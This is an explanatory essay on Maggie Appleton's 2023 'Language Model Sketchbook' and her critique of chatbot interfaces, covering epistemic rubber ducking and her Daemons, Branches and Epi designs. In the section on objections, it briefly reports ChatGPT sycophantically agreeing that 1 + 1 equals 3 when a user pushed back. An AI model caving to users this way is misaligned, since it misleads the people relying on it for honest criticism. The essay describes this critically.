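# Maggie Appleton's "Language Model Sketchbook, or Why I Hate Chatbots"

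## The essay and its idea of a model as a thinking partner

Maggie Appleton's *Language Model Sketchbook, or Why I Hate Chatbots* is a short illustrated essay from 2023 about how people might work with the kind of AI program that runs ChatGPT. Most people first used these programs through a chat box, which Appleton calls the lazy solution. She sketches three alternative interfaces to help people write or reason. The text is only a few hundred words long, and she explains much of the thinking behind it in an unfinished draft, a conference talk and a podcast interview from around the same time.

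Appleton is a designer with a degree in cultural anthropology. According to her *About* page, she switched from anthropology to design and illustration to pay the rent, and later moved into interface design. From the summer of 2022 to June 2024 she was the founding product designer of Elicit. Since October 2025 she has been a staff research engineer at GitHub Next, the research arm of the code-hosting company GitHub.

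Elicit is a research tool that uses language models to speed up literature reviews. A government deciding whether to give every child iron supplements, for example, first has to review the published research, which can mean reading tens of thousands of papers. Elicit finds papers and pulls the relevant data into a table. Appleton said in ShopTalk Show's *Language Models, AI, and Digital Gardens with Maggie Appleton* that the company had reached above 90% accuracy on most answers, but that science and medicine need better. Part of her job was therefore to design for answers that might be wrong, and the interface shows researchers the exact quotation in the paper behind each answer. By the time she wrote the essay, she had spent most of a year designing for a program that is usually, but not always, right.

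### Language models, chat and tools for thought

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from large amounts of text. In *Squish Meets Structure*, a conference talk on designing with these models, Appleton (2023) gives the example of "Rubber ducks are", which a model will probably continue with "yellow" or something about small bath toys, because such continuations are likely given its training text. The text that goes into the model is the prompt. The user can write it, or a designer can write it in advance and hide it in the software. A chatbot is a product with a chat interface, a text box in which a person and a model take turns writing messages.

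Appleton told her conference audience that she became interested in language models through "tools for thought". The phrase covers software and practices meant to help people think, such as note-taking apps, and also the community that designs and writes about them. According to an October 2021 entry in Appleton's *Now* (2026), a dated log on her website, she left an illustration and design job to get closer to that community. This background helps explain why, in the essay, she is less interested in what a model can do for a person than in what a person can work out with a model's help.

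In her talk, Appleton says that OpenAI released GPT-3, which she counts as the first really capable language model, in May 2020, and that GitHub's programming assistant Copilot followed in June 2021. When she started learning about the subject in February 2022, very few people knew or cared about GPT-3. Then ChatGPT came out that November and "suddenly everyone cared a ton", even though the underlying technology had not changed much. OpenAI had used human ratings to steer the model towards the answers people wanted, and people could now converse with it, whereas GPT-3 users had mostly given it text to complete. If that account is right, language models owe much of their fame to a change of interface. The change also left most people thinking of chatting as the way to use a language model, and Appleton wanted to challenge that idea.

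### The essay in outline

*all written video podcast*, a third-party copy of her site's feed, dates the essay to 12 June 2023, just over six months after ChatGPT's release. Appleton opens by admitting that "we don't quite know what to do with language models yet." Her main hunch is that they are useful as "epistemic rubber ducks", which people can bounce ideas off and think through problems with. She grants that models have other uses, but she is most curious about this one.

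She turns to chatbots only after this, and she is milder about them than her title. She calls chat "a great solution in a lot of cases" and describes it as flexible, familiar and easy to implement. Her complaint is that designers reach for it first and stop there, when many less obvious interfaces are possible. She says she is brewing an anti-chatbot tirade, but she leaves it out and refers readers to friends who have written on the subject. The rest of the essay, which ends with "More to come", shows three items from a large file of interface sketches. In Daemons, background characters comment on a draft as its author writes. Branches lays out chains of causes and consequences. Epi puts a set of reasoning aids in a right-click menu.

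Appleton does not name the friends. One is very probably Amelia Wattenberger, a designer and developer whose essay *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future* argues against chat at greater length. Appleton calls Wattenberger "my friend" in her talk. The dates also fit, because the programmer Simon Willison linked to Wattenberger's essay in his blog entry *15th May 2023*, four weeks before Appleton published hers. One of the hosts of ShopTalk Show also recalled the two women having a similar thought around the same time. It is unclear who the other friends were.

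Appleton files the piece under *Notes* on her site, a section she describes as "loose, unopinionated notes on things I don't entirely understand yet". That description is fair except for "unopinionated", since the title says she hates chatbots. On the podcast she put the title down to her own "snarkiness". She offers ideas for interfaces and reports no tests with users, so the sketches are best read as proposals about what might help. The argument therefore rests mostly on the idea behind them, the rubber duck.

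### What an epistemic rubber duck is

The name comes from a programmers' habit. Norman (2025), in *AI and the value of thinking out loud*, describes a programmer explaining code line by line to a rubber duck until the programmer spots the problem. The duck does not have to understand anything. Appleton (2023), in *Epistemic Rubber Ducking with Large Language Models*, traces the term to a story in *The Pragmatic Programmer* about someone who carried an actual rubber duck around for this purpose. She uses it mainly for the human version, in which a colleague listens, perhaps asks an occasional question, and leaves the solving to the person with the problem.

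That text, the draft mentioned above, has the fullest definition of epistemic rubber ducking. Epistemology is the study of how people know what they know, including whether a claim is valid, how strong the counter-arguments are, whether the evidence comes from a reliable source, and whether some bias is at work. In epistemic rubber ducking, a person talks through an idea, claim or opinion they already hold, and a partner helps them examine it on those points. The partner asks questions and suggests ideas, and the person is free to ignore all of them. The partner may criticise, but in a way that shows the other side of the question and the gaps in the argument. Appleton rules out a relentless devil's advocate because she thinks nobody would put up with one for long.

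Unlike a bath toy, Appleton's epistemic duck replies, so it could help a person think in two ways. One is by getting them to put a half-formed thought into words. Norman describes getting plainly wrong replies from a chatbot, having an idea while rejecting them, and then writing the piece without the chatbot. The quality of the replies hardly matters for this purpose, and a plastic duck might do nearly as well. The other is through the content of the replies, such as an objection or a question the person would not have come up with alone. Appleton needs this second benefit because she compares the model to a good debate partner, so its replies have to be worth considering even if some are wrong.

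### Oracle, search engine, ghostwriter

Appleton defines the duck largely by contrast with what people were doing with GPT-3. She mainly argues against treating the model as an oracle, a machine that knows the answer. She collected GPT-3's scores on standard question sets, and they were poor. On questions that people commonly type into Google, it got 15% right, or 30% when the prompt included a few worked examples, against 90% for humans. On a set of 817 questions about which many people hold false beliefs, it got 20%, against 94% for humans, and a more careful prompt raised its score only to 58%. Those figures are for a model from 2020 and don't measure the performance of current ones. She also argues more broadly that decades of stories about all-knowing machines had taught people to expect an oracle, and that a text box which answers every question in the same confident tone did nothing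 to correct that expectation.

People were also using GPT-3 in place of Google and Wikipedia. A search engine returns pages whose authors a reader can check, but a model on its own gives no source for its statements. Appleton tried Riff, a chatbot that plays a professor and fetches extra material from the web, and asked it for books on digital anthropology, a field she knows well. It recommended one by Paul Hockings, a real anthropologist who has written no such book. She thought this mixture of fact and invention might be more dangerous than pure invention, because someone who checks one or two facts and finds them correct will tend to trust the rest.

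A model can also act as a ghostwriter. Appleton typed the title "Chinese Economic Influence" into a writing app called Moonbeam, clicked a series of buttons and received a coherent essay on a subject she knows almost nothing about. Its claims were so sweeping that she doubted anyone could check them. Accuracy is only part of the problem, because a ghostwriter supplies the thought as well as the words. A model used as a rubber duck can't help until the person brings a thought of their own.

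On ShopTalk Show, a host said he might ask a model something without trusting it, just to get past writer's block. Appleton replied that this was her favourite way to use one, and that most people should for now treat models as "rubber ducks and not sources of truth at all". She also described dictating ideas for blog posts and having a model answer in text.

The remark fits a little oddly with her job, since Elicit gives researchers facts. But Elicit treats the paper as the source of truth, and the model finds the relevant sentence for the researcher to read. This also qualifies one of the stronger claims in her draft, that trust is all or nothing because a reader who gets 90 correct answers out of 100 can't tell which ten are false. That is true when the answers come alone. If each comes with a quotation the reader can check, the reader can find the false ones, though checking takes time.

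### One claim, two questions

Suppose a writer drafts the sentence "Giving every schoolchild iron supplements would raise exam results" and asks a model whether it is true. The reply is yes, with a percentage and the name of a study. She can't tell from the reply whether the study exists, because an invented one reads just like a real one. If the reply is wrong and she believes it, she will publish the mistake under her name. To catch it, she would have to look up the research, which is the work she was hoping to skip.

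Now she asks what a critic would say against the sentence. The model lists several objections: many of the children may not lack iron, too much iron can do harm, the trials may have taken place where diets were far worse, and the money might do more good spent on breakfasts. She can weigh most of these against her own draft. Another objection completely misreads her claim, and she dismisses it in ten seconds. The point about diets prompts her to check where her evidence comes from, and it would be useful even if the model had no information about where the trials took place.

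If nine in ten of a model's replies are good, as Appleton has it, a writer who accepts ten answers as facts will put about one falsehood in her piece without knowing where it is. If she asks for ten objections to her argument instead, about one will be bad, and she can read it and drop it. The same error rate does less harm here because an objection is only a reason to look at her argument again, whereas an answer she accepts as fact becomes one of its premises.

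The duck is therefore safer, but it can still mislead the writer. If the imagined critic cites a trial that found no effect and she deletes her sentence because of it, she is treating the model as an oracle again without noticing, however she worded the question. An objection that the model fails to raise is probably a worse problem, since nothing on the screen shows that it is missing and she may conclude that her claim has survived a serious test. Models can also give way too easily. In her talk, Appleton showed ChatGPT answering 1 + 1 correctly and then agreeing that the answer was 3 when the user challenged it. This is a simple case of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Sycophancy is more damaging in a debate partner than in almost any other role a model could play, and Appleton later wrote a separate essay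 about it.

The draft's argument rests on models being unreliable, so it may weaken as they improve. Appleton set this limit herself, writing that people should stop treating models as oracles "until language models get a lot better". They got better quickly. She now dates the draft to the start of 2023 but also calls it pre-ChatGPT, and both can't be right. A joke about Rishi Sunak having just become prime minister suggests that she began it in the autumn of 2022. Her log for June 2023 mentions notes from that October on GPT-3 and truthfulness that already seemed to come from "a completely different world". By the time of her talk, she was telling designers that models answered test questions better than most people could.

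In a note she added to the draft in 2026, Appleton calls the gap between the models of then and now "slightly wild" and says that the core argument holds up. If it does, it must rest on her other reason, given in the *Sketchbook*, that arguing with a good partner strengthens a person's own reasoning. A more accurate model does not weaken that reason, because a writer who takes a correct answer on trust has still not practised working one out. But this is a claim about the effect on people, so better benchmark scores cannot settle it. In March 2025 Appleton was building Lodestone, a new set of prototypes based on the idea that models could get people to think more, and in her log she described her thesis as "unproven".

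## The case against the chat box as the default

Appleton left her anti-chatbot tirade out of the *Sketchbook*, but much of it turns up in her conference talk and on the podcast, and Wattenberger's essay supplies the rest. The argument has four premises:

- An empty text box does not show people what they can do with it.
- Writing good prompts is the designer's job, and chat passes it to the user.
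- Chat separates a model's answers from the work they are about.
- Chat spread because it is cheap to build, whether or not it suits the task.

Appleton concludes only that designers should stop treating chat as the default. She grants that chat works well in many cases, so citing such cases does not refute her. A critic would need to explain why designers should start from chat before they know anything about the task.

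### The empty box

Appleton complains about apps that present a blank "Magic AI" field and claim it can do anything. Users then have to work out what they can do there, what they should do, and what the field is for. "This thing has no affordances!" she says, meaning that it lacks features that show people what they can do with it, as a handle shows that they can pull a door. The apps' claim was also false, since no such field in 2023 could get her a large cappuccino in half an hour.

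Wattenberger compares the box with gloves. Their shape shows where they go, and their material shows what they are for: metal mesh against injury, rubber against chemicals, leather for riding a motorcycle. A chat box looks just like a search box, a login form or a credit card field. Her comparison adds to the door handle example that people can also see from a good tool how not to use it. They can see that rubber gloves won't protect them from a saw, but a chat box accepts questions the model can't answer as readily as those it can.

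Wattenberger concedes that users learn what works, but points out that every user then has to learn separately what a designer could have built in once. Piras, in *When Words Cannot Describe*, a 2024 article for designers, gives a reason this learning may be slow. A model always returns some response, often a confident one, so people who ask badly may never realize it.

A harder objection is that a box without visible limits also serves needs that no designer foresaw. Someone who wants to know whether a eulogy for a difficult uncle is too kind can type the question, but won't find a button for it. Piras also cites usability research showing that menus tend to become unusable as features are added. Replacing the text field with a toolbar may therefore give users too many visible options instead of too few.

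Some products combine the two. On ShopTalk Show, the host Chris Coyier described using a test version of Photoshop to widen a tightly cropped picture of a hamburger. A button filled the new space without instructions, and the text field below it was optional. He typed something vague, then saw a tip that leaving the field blank might have worked better. Appleton's complaint is more about the empty text box than about conversation. "Wow, this is a UI in a chatbot," she said admiringly of the image generator Midjourney, which ran inside the chat app Discord and let people adjust a picture by clicking arrows and a zoom emoji.

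### Who writes the prompt

Appleton's main objection on the podcast was that designers were "trying to put all the cognitive load onto the user". She thinks of prompts as something like code. The makers of an app should write, test and refine them, and give users an app whose purpose is obvious. She doubted that a user would write a better prompt in five minutes than a team could in a week. At Elicit, a full-time team graded the model's answers and used the grades to improve the system, which nobody would do for a prompt they meant to use twice.

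Hidden prompts reduce the user's control, however, and Appleton acknowledged "a little bit of a debate" about this. She could imagine people getting used to seeing and editing the prompt behind a function. Control matters a good deal when the model serves as a thinking partner. Suppose a button labelled "Find weak arguments" runs a hidden prompt that tells the model to be gentle. A writer who gets three mild remarks can't tell whether her draft is strong or the prompt softened the criticism. A tested default prompt that users can open and change would deal with this, even if few people ever opened it.

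Wattenberger's solution is to break the prompt into parts. She goes through a popular prompt for a dream interpreter and shows that each sentence supplies a piece of context, such as the role the model should play or the kind of answer the user wants. An interface can collect these pieces through controls, so that users make the choices only they can make and the designer handles the wording. In her writing prototype, users specify the kind of text, who the author is, how the text should feel and which writers inspire the author. In a prototype for technical documentation, her team added sliders so that a beginner and an expert would get different answers.

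How much a prompt's wording matters has probably changed since 2023, when Appleton said that telling a model it was clever and truthful led to substantially more correct answers. If newer models handle plain requests well, a designer gains less from spending a week polishing a prompt. People still have to know what to ask for, and a hidden prompt can help with that only if the designer correctly guessed what they need.

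### Answers in one place, work in another

Wattenberger gave ChatGPT a paragraph from *Walden* in which Henry David Thoreau considers the pond as a place of business. She asked it to make the text better, and then to use more active language. Each time she got back a whole new paragraph, and she had to scroll between versions and compare them line by line to find what had changed. Thoreau warns that anyone building there must drive their own piles, and both rewrites leave out the piles. Wattenberger doesn't mention this change, and a writer could easily miss it.

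Appleton wants a "working buffer", a copy of the text that stays in place while the edits accumulate, and she considers chat without one "a complete non-starter" for editing. She also compares writing with painting. A painter works close to the canvas and chooses when to step back and judge it, whereas a writer using chat has to stop, wait and evaluate with each message.

Designers can fix much of this by putting the document next to the conversation. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) point to two products from companies best known for chatbots. In Anthropic's Claude Design, the user edits a generated canvas directly. Google's NotebookLM is built around the user's own sources, with citations in the text.

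Keeping the chat separate from the draft may even help for some purposes. The writer has to decide to change the draft after reading a reply in another window, whereas a suggestion inside the draft is easy to accept without much thought. When Appleton dictates ideas to a model, she isn't working in a finished draft, so the Walden example is good evidence about editing but weaker evidence about using a model as a rubber duck to talk through ideas.

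### Cheap to build

Piras quotes Appleton's phrase "the lazy solution" and supports it by citing the AI researcher Linus Lee, who calls a conversational interface "the easiest and most natural way" to package a language model. The model takes in text and returns text, so a chat window amounts to "exposing the algorithm's raw interface". Piras also cites reporting in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview". Employees' highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users, about a tenth of the real number.

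That story supports Appleton less than it seems to. It suggests that OpenAI had not settled on chat as the ideal product. But more people came than anyone there expected, and by her own account the underlying technology had hardly changed. Chat's low cost explains why companies offer it but not why people took to it. The premise shows only that chat's spread is poor evidence that it fits a given product.

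That is still useful against a company that copies ChatGPT because ChatGPT succeeded. People had written to Appleton saying their company was panicking about AI and asking whether they should "put a chatbot in the corner". She told them to win over their best product manager and start from what users needed, which might be better documentation search or help for newcomers.

Piras adds that conversation is cheap to build but expensive to run, because every message calls the model. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* comparison between using a large model to summarise email and delivering a pizza by Lamborghini. Replacing the chat box with a button saves money only if ordinary software can do the task instead of the model.

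He does not expect chat to disappear. Command lines survived the arrival of windows and icons because technical users still find them faster and more flexible, and he thinks interface styles will continue to coexist. Search engines, for example, now offer search and chat side by side, as *Panmodal Information Interaction* describes. This coexistence is evidence against the title of Wattenberger's essay, *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, but it is consistent with Appleton's view that chat should be one option among many.

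### Tools the size of a spell-checker

Appleton wants "tiny, sharp, specific tools" instead of a universal chat box. She says in her talk that most uses of language models should be "spell-check sized", meaning they do one thing well. A spell-checker is a good example to follow because everyone knows what it is for, it works on the text in front of the writer, and the writer can judge each suggestion in a second or two.

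Her main example is TextFX, which Google made with rappers and poets and released in 2023. It offers a handful of separate functions, including ones that suggest similes, find alliteration, look for what two things have in common, and change the point of view. A rapper who wants alliteration picks that function instead of writing a prompt. Appleton also shows a tool that Wattenberger was building, which colours a draft to mark long and short sentences, happy and sad passages, or abstract and concrete language. This is arguably the better example for her purposes because the tool doesn't write anything. A writer who sees that a page has turned abstract still has to decide what to do about it.

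Small tools are also easier to check. When Appleton asked GPT-4 about the side effects of magnesium supplements, she got a plausible list with no sources. She would have the software find papers, rank them by relevance, work through narrower questions about dosage or age, and then summarise, each as a separate step. The final list might look much the same, but a person could inspect each step's input and output.

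Single-purpose tools have a weakness as aids to thinking, though. A writer who clicks "simile" has already decided that her sentence needs a simile, but a good debate partner might tell her that the sentence is fine and the paragraph is in the wrong place. A conversation can move from one problem to another, but a set of single-purpose tools can't unless someone designs one that looks for problems.

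### The case in 2026

By 2026 the complaint was common among designers, though most who made it didn't credit Appleton. Piras quotes her, and the talk *Thinking Outside the Bots* lists both her essay and Wattenberger's as references. The talk's three complaints about chatbots, "no direction", "no context" and "no resolution", overlap with theirs. Ghosh and colleagues cite neither of them, and two other critics from 2026, Victor Yocco and Ilya Birman, don't name Appleton. These critics may have reached the same view independently or picked it up from others in the field.

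In *Matching AI Modality To User Intent* (*Smashing Magazine*), Yocco (2026) calls defaulting to chat "conversational tunnel vision". He pays more attention than Appleton did to where people are and what their hands are doing. His opening example is a traveller running through an airport with a suitcase and a coffee. She has to stop and type a long booking reference into a chat box, and the reply puts the gate number at the end of a paragraph about the weather. He wants designers to watch people at work before choosing an interface, and to ask whether they can type, look at a screen or speak aloud, and how much attention they can spare. He keeps chat for ambiguous or exploratory questions. Andru and Saksena (2026), at Adobe, propose a similar procedure in *Interface Framework for Human-AI Collaboration within Intelligent User Interface Ecosystems*. It starts with the risk of the task, then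 considers its complexity and how independently the AI acts and reasons.

Yocco's best evidence comes from a national utility whose technicians work near live wires in thick gloves. They had been using manuals on tablets. Under the new design, they ask questions aloud and hear short answers, then get a large visual display once they are back in the truck. He reports that diagnosis took 20% less time. This is a good argument for watching people at work, but the new design did not replace a chatbot, and half of it is a conversation in which the technician asks a question and hears a reply.

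Ghosh and colleagues make a much broader case. They argue that chat is not a neutral choice of interface. A search engine returns sources that people have to compare, and a spreadsheet shows its assumptions in formulas, but a chatbot usually gives a single fluent answer and rarely invites the user to dispute it. As people and employers come to rely on such answers, they argue, workers lose skills, entry-level jobs disappear, and money and electricity flow into data centres at the expense of other kinds of AI. They propose four remedies:

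- more systems for specific tasks, without conversation
- modular components whose inputs and outputs people can inspect
- chatbots that offer several perspectives instead of one
- public policy, such as government purchasing rules that favour transparent tools

For interfaces they suggest sliders, simulations and rule-based editors, with natural language as a supplement.

Many of these harms would remain if another interface replaced the chat box. The paper cites a finding that models from different families, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of two answers. A menu item labelled "metaphor" would presumably produce the same two, and it would run in the same data centres. The paper's claim about single, undisputed answers does concern the interface, and it is close to Appleton's objection to oracles. The four researchers add that the long-term effects on thinking still need study,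 and that they object only to chat's monopoly. They disclose that they used Claude and Gemini for "conversational brainstorming" before writing the paper by hand.

### When the model works alone

The arguments from 2023 concern people and models taking turns. Models now also work as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. According to AI Guild Blue's *Stop Designing the Chat Box* (2026), the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen divided AI interaction into three styles on 14 October 2026. In turn-taking, which includes chat, the user and the computer wait for each other. Task agents work for hours or days and return when they finish. Always-on agents "don't wait for your turn, and they may even play it for you."

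The empty box matters more with agents than with earlier chatbots. An agent with a web browser might now be able to get Appleton's cappuccino, so the claim that it can do anything is less absurd, but a misjudged request can waste a day instead of a minute. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), participants generally completed the simple tasks they were given, but their idea of what the agents could do did not match the agents' actual abilities.

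The premise about prompts needs rewording. Nielsen says in *Intent by Discovery* that a usable instruction to an AI system includes the desired outcome, the constraints, and a boundary on what the system may do. A designer can build a form with fields for all three, but only the user can fill it in. This favours Wattenberger's controls over Appleton's hidden prompts. It also leaves users with plenty of work, and they don't always keep up. Nielsen Norman Group's *Context Libraries* reports that even heavy users of Claude rarely edit the files of background information they keep for it, and often can't find them.

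Agents partly solve the separation that bothered Wattenberger, since they can change the files themselves, but nobody is watching when they do. A person reviewing a day of an agent's work faces the Walden problem on a much larger scale. In *Slow AI*, Nielsen (2025) warns that people forget the context of a task during a long wait, and recommends checkpoints and partial results. AI Guild Blue wants agents to return a record of exactly what changed instead of a summary.

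The premise that a chat box is cheap to build is now the most outdated, because the leading chatbot is no longer just a text box. In *Interfaces in the Age of AI*, Birman lists ChatGPT's Chat, Work and Codex sections, its sidebars, libraries, modes and switches, and calls the result "a complete mess". That interface can't have been cheap to build, and it is hardly clearer than an empty text box. Birman adds that agents create new design work that users don't see, because somebody has to decide which actions an agent can take inside a product, what to call them and what data they accept. Those actions sound a lot like Appleton's set of small tools, except that the agent picks which one to use.

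That exception is a problem for her larger aim. Wattenberger warned in 2023 of a "No man's land" between using a tool and operating a machine, where people still have to make decisions but no longer control the outcome. Nielsen says users are moving from operator to supervisor, and a supervisor of agents could easily end up in that position. Approving an agent's finished argument gives a person no more practice than trusting an oracle does. But always-on agents could also interrupt people to make them think again, and Appleton had already sketched a version of this in Daemons.

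## How Daemons, Branches and Epi work

Daemons is the one sketch in which Appleton has the software comment unasked. Putting a single paragraph through all three shows how else they differ. The paragraph below is invented, and so are all the responses to it in this section. A woman is writing to her local council:

> The library should stop charging fines for late books. Fines keep poorer families away, so more people will join once the fines are gone. Borrowers will bring the books back anyway.

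### Daemons

Appleton asks readers to imagine that their writing software has a few characters in the background who suggest ideas "every now and then". The essay describes five of them:

- a devil's advocate
- one that encourages the writer and compliments the writing
- one that condenses ideas into shorter statements
- one that fetches evidence and research
- one that elaborates on points the writer hasn't fully explained

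The list ends with "etc.", so these are examples. On ShopTalk Show, Appleton added a copy editor "who just cares about grammar" and called the encouraging character a cheerleader. She also said the user assigns the characters, so a writer could presumably leave out the cheerleader.

Each daemon reads the text as the writer writes. If it finds something within its role, it highlights the sentence and suggests a revision or asks her to defend a claim. She alone judges whether the comment is any good, and she can act on it or keep writing, in which case it fades.

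In the letter about fines, the devil's advocate might highlight the last sentence and ask why anyone would return a book on time without a fine. The evidence finder might offer membership figures from a library that had dropped its fines. The elaborator might suggest adding a sentence to explain that a family with an unpaid fine can't borrow anything, and the condenser might suggest merging the first two sentences. Those last two suggestions conflict, and Appleton doesn't describe a way to settle such conflicts. The writer has to decide whether her paragraph should be longer or shorter, which seems fair.

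Each role depends on a hidden prompt. On the podcast, Coyier guessed that the software quotes a paragraph and adds a prewritten instruction, such as to elaborate on it "like a sophomore in college would", and Appleton replied, "Exactly." But Coyier was picturing a writer who selects a paragraph and clicks "elaborate", while Appleton had just described characters that comment without being asked. The same prompt could work for both versions. The Data Savvy Corner's *Daemon AI Assistants* (2026), a working prototype inspired by her sketch, uses clicks. The difference matters because a writer who clicks has already decided that the paragraph needs attention.

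Software that comments unasked also needs a rule for when not to comment. Suppose each of five daemons comments on one sentence in ten. On a 50-sentence draft, the writer gets 25 comments, or one for every two sentences. If the daemons pick their sentences independently, about 20 sentences get at least one comment and about four get two or more. That is far more than "every now and then", even though each daemon comments fairly rarely. The real total would probably be higher, because each sentence the writer revises gives all five daemons new text to comment on. Limiting each daemon to one comment per draft would keep the total to five.

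Fading stops the comments from piling up, but a serious objection may fade as quickly as a quibble about a comma. Appleton doesn't mention any way to recover a faded comment.

Appleton pronounces "daemon" as "day-mon", though she has heard that "dee-mon" is correct. The word has two senses, and she doesn't explain which she meant. In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background without a user directly controlling it, such as one that starts other jobs at set times. Programmers at MIT adopted the word in the 1960s, after an imaginary creature in physics that sorts molecules. In ancient Greece, a daimon was a spirit between gods and humans, and later writers often treated it as a personal guardian. Both senses suit the sketch, and The Digital Review's *Daemons Ghosts* also applies both to AI writing tools, describing a daemon "whispering ideas in a writer's ear".

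The best-known Greek case is Socrates, who reported an inner voice that stopped him when he was about to make a mistake. In Plato's account, the voice never recommended anything or gave reasons, and Socrates took its silence as approval. Appleton's daemons give more feedback, but the woman writing to the council would still be unwise to take a daemon's silence as approval, since it may have missed a problem.

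### Branches

Branches is a sketch of a way to explore chains of cause and effect suggested by a language model. Appleton thinks understanding an issue often means asking what caused it and what is likely to happen next. People usually find out through research and by thinking hard alone, but she had found models "quite good at suggesting reasonable cause-and-effect chains".

Appleton says little about the mechanics. Presumably the user first names an event or issue. The model then draws on what she calls its "latent knowledge", meaning whatever it learned in training, to produce a series of linked causes or consequences. She leaves the checking to the user, who should not take the suggestions "as gospel".

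The letter writer might enter "The library stops charging fines". Working backward, the model might suggest that the council wants more members, or that collecting fines costs more than they bring in. Working forward, it might suggest that people with old debts return to the library, so loans rise and the waiting lists for popular books get longer. Her paragraph doesn't mention waiting lists, and she may now want to ask the council for extra copies. She would be less likely to get that idea from comments on the sentences she had already written.

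Each of those three forward links sounds sensible. But if each is independently 90% likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With six links, the chance falls to 53%.

Real links may not be independent, because one mistaken assumption can make several of them wrong. This makes only a moderate difference for a chain this short, because the chance that all three links are right is between 70% and 90% no matter how the errors are related.

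The number of links to check grows faster than the length of the chain. If the writer asks for three consequences at each of three steps, she gets 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 links, and at the same error rate about four of them are false. She would do best to check the first three, since twelve others depend on each.

A link can also be true but hardly matter. Loans might rise by only 1%, for example, and nobody would wait a day longer for a book. A chain of causes written in words doesn't show how large each effect is, so it is better for finding possibilities than for predicting what will happen. That may be enough for the letter writer, who only needs to know what the council might ask her.

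### Epi

Epi is for people doing research or writing non-fiction. The writer chooses a command from a right-click menu. Appleton imagines Epi rephrasing a sentence, criticising an idea, finding evidence for a claim, generating research questions and pointing out assumptions.

In her talk, Appleton shows a prototype that offers "a very specific set of commands to run over the text you've highlighted". She doesn't name it, but the description fits Epi. In this prototype, the writer chooses when to ask for help, which passage to highlight and which command to run, then decides what to do with the response. Appleton doesn't say where the response appears.

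Suppose the letter writer selects her second sentence and asks for its assumptions. The response lists two. One is that fines keep poorer families away, when the cause might be the opening hours or the bus fare. The other is that those families would hear about the change. She then asks for research questions and gets a useful one about what happened to membership in towns that had already dropped fines. But the same menu also offers to rephrase the sentence, and she could just as easily have chosen that and got a smoother version of the same unsupported claim.

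Appleton writes that she loves interfaces with "a tightly-scoped and specific purpose", but she presents Epi as a departure from this, a more general assistant, because models can help researchers and non-fiction writers in many small ways. The departure is smaller than it sounds, because each command in Epi's broad menu does one thing, and the menu shows writers what they can do, unlike an empty text box.

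Epi depends on the writer to notice where the problems are. The last sentence in her paragraph is probably the weakest, and in this example she never clicks on it. A devil's advocate reading along might have flagged it.

### Composition, or reasoning in small steps

The step-by-step search on magnesium supplements in Appleton's talk is an example of what she calls composition, in which designers break a large piece of reasoning into small steps that people can inspect and give each one to a model or to ordinary software. Elicit found its quotations this way. A model picked out the paragraphs that mentioned the user's subject and looked in them for relevant sentences, which the system then ranked. Appleton calls each step that uses a model a "tiny reasoning engine". One such step might only look for contradictions between claims.

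The main advantage is that people can find out where a mistake happened. Appleton was one of seven authors of *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a paper on this from Ought, the research lab that created Elicit. The team used a model to determine whether medical trials had included a placebo. Their first version answered using only the paragraph it rated most relevant in each paper, and it was right for 71% of 48 trials. In all 14 errors, the trial did have a placebo, and the intermediate steps showed that the software had failed to select the passage that said so most clearly. Mainly for this reason, the team had the model answer the question for every paragraph and then combined the answers, and accuracy rose to 98%.

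They also tried a simple search for words such as "placebo", which got 94%, so splitting up the reasoning gained little over that. It gained far more when the task was to describe the placebo. The keyword search got 10%, the first version 25% and the final one 65%, though on only 20 trials. These results come from 2022 models. A current model might not need the extra steps to get the right answer, but a person who wants to know where the answer came from would still need them.

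Composition can also give users more control. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) describes a chain of prompts that rewrites blunt feedback on a presentation. The first step lists the problems, the next suggests remedies for each, and the last turns everything into a friendly paragraph. A user can delete a silly remedy before the last step runs. In a study with 20 participants, people did better with chains than with a single prompt about 82% of the time, using the same model for both. They also found chains more transparent and easier to control. But each step builds on the one before, so an uncaught early error carries through to the end.

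Epi follows the principle most closely. The writer runs one small step, reads the result and decides what to do next, so she sees everything that passes between the steps. Daemons also gives each character a small task, and the writer can see the highlighted sentence and the comment on it. The evidence finder is harder to inspect because its task combines searching, reading and ranking. If the writer sees only the quotation it chose, she can't tell whether it left out studies that found the opposite.

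Branches displays a chain of steps in the world, which makes it look like composition, but these steps need not match the ones the model took to reach its answer. When Elicit returns a sentence, the user can compare it with the paper. But a claim that more loans will lengthen waiting lists may have no document supporting it, so the letter writer has to do her own research to check it. Reppert and colleagues could trace errors partly because they had correct answers to compare against, which the letter writer lacks.

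Showing her the links is still useful. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues that for tasks such as long-range forecasting, people often can't wait for the outcome to learn whether a system is reliable, so they have to judge its reasoning. Engineers similarly trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. The letter writer can't yet know whether membership will rise, but she can ask a librarian today whether people with unpaid fines stay away.

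### Spell-checkers, code completion and Programmable Notes

Like a spell-checker, Daemons marks the text without being asked. But a spell-checker has a list of correct words, and it can leave its underline in place until the writer deals with it. There is no such list for judging whether borrowers will return their books, so a comment that fades is probably better for an objection. Epi's right-click menu is also familiar, since many programs already put spelling corrections there.

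Coyier compared Daemons with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Both work in the background without needing prompts from the user. But Copilot supplies the next lines of code, which the programmer can run to see whether they work. Most of the daemons respond to what the writer has already written, and she has no comparable test for their objections.

The closest precedent is Appleton's earlier essay *Programmable Notes*. It probably dates from early 2022, since Mark Bernstein mentioned on his website that March an essay of hers about active agents in note-taking. She complained that note-taking software just stores notes and leaves people to remember them. She wanted it to act on them through "agents", simple programs that run a sequence of actions when triggered by, for example, the time of day or something the user types. An agent might ask the user a question,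 change a note or fetch information from a website. With a plug-in for the note-taking app Roam, people could already set up a prompt asking what was on their mind that day, or pull up a random entry from a list of writing ideas. She also imagined agents that would argue with the user about how sound a point was. She admitted that they might be naive, but thought they would be "still better than no partner at all."

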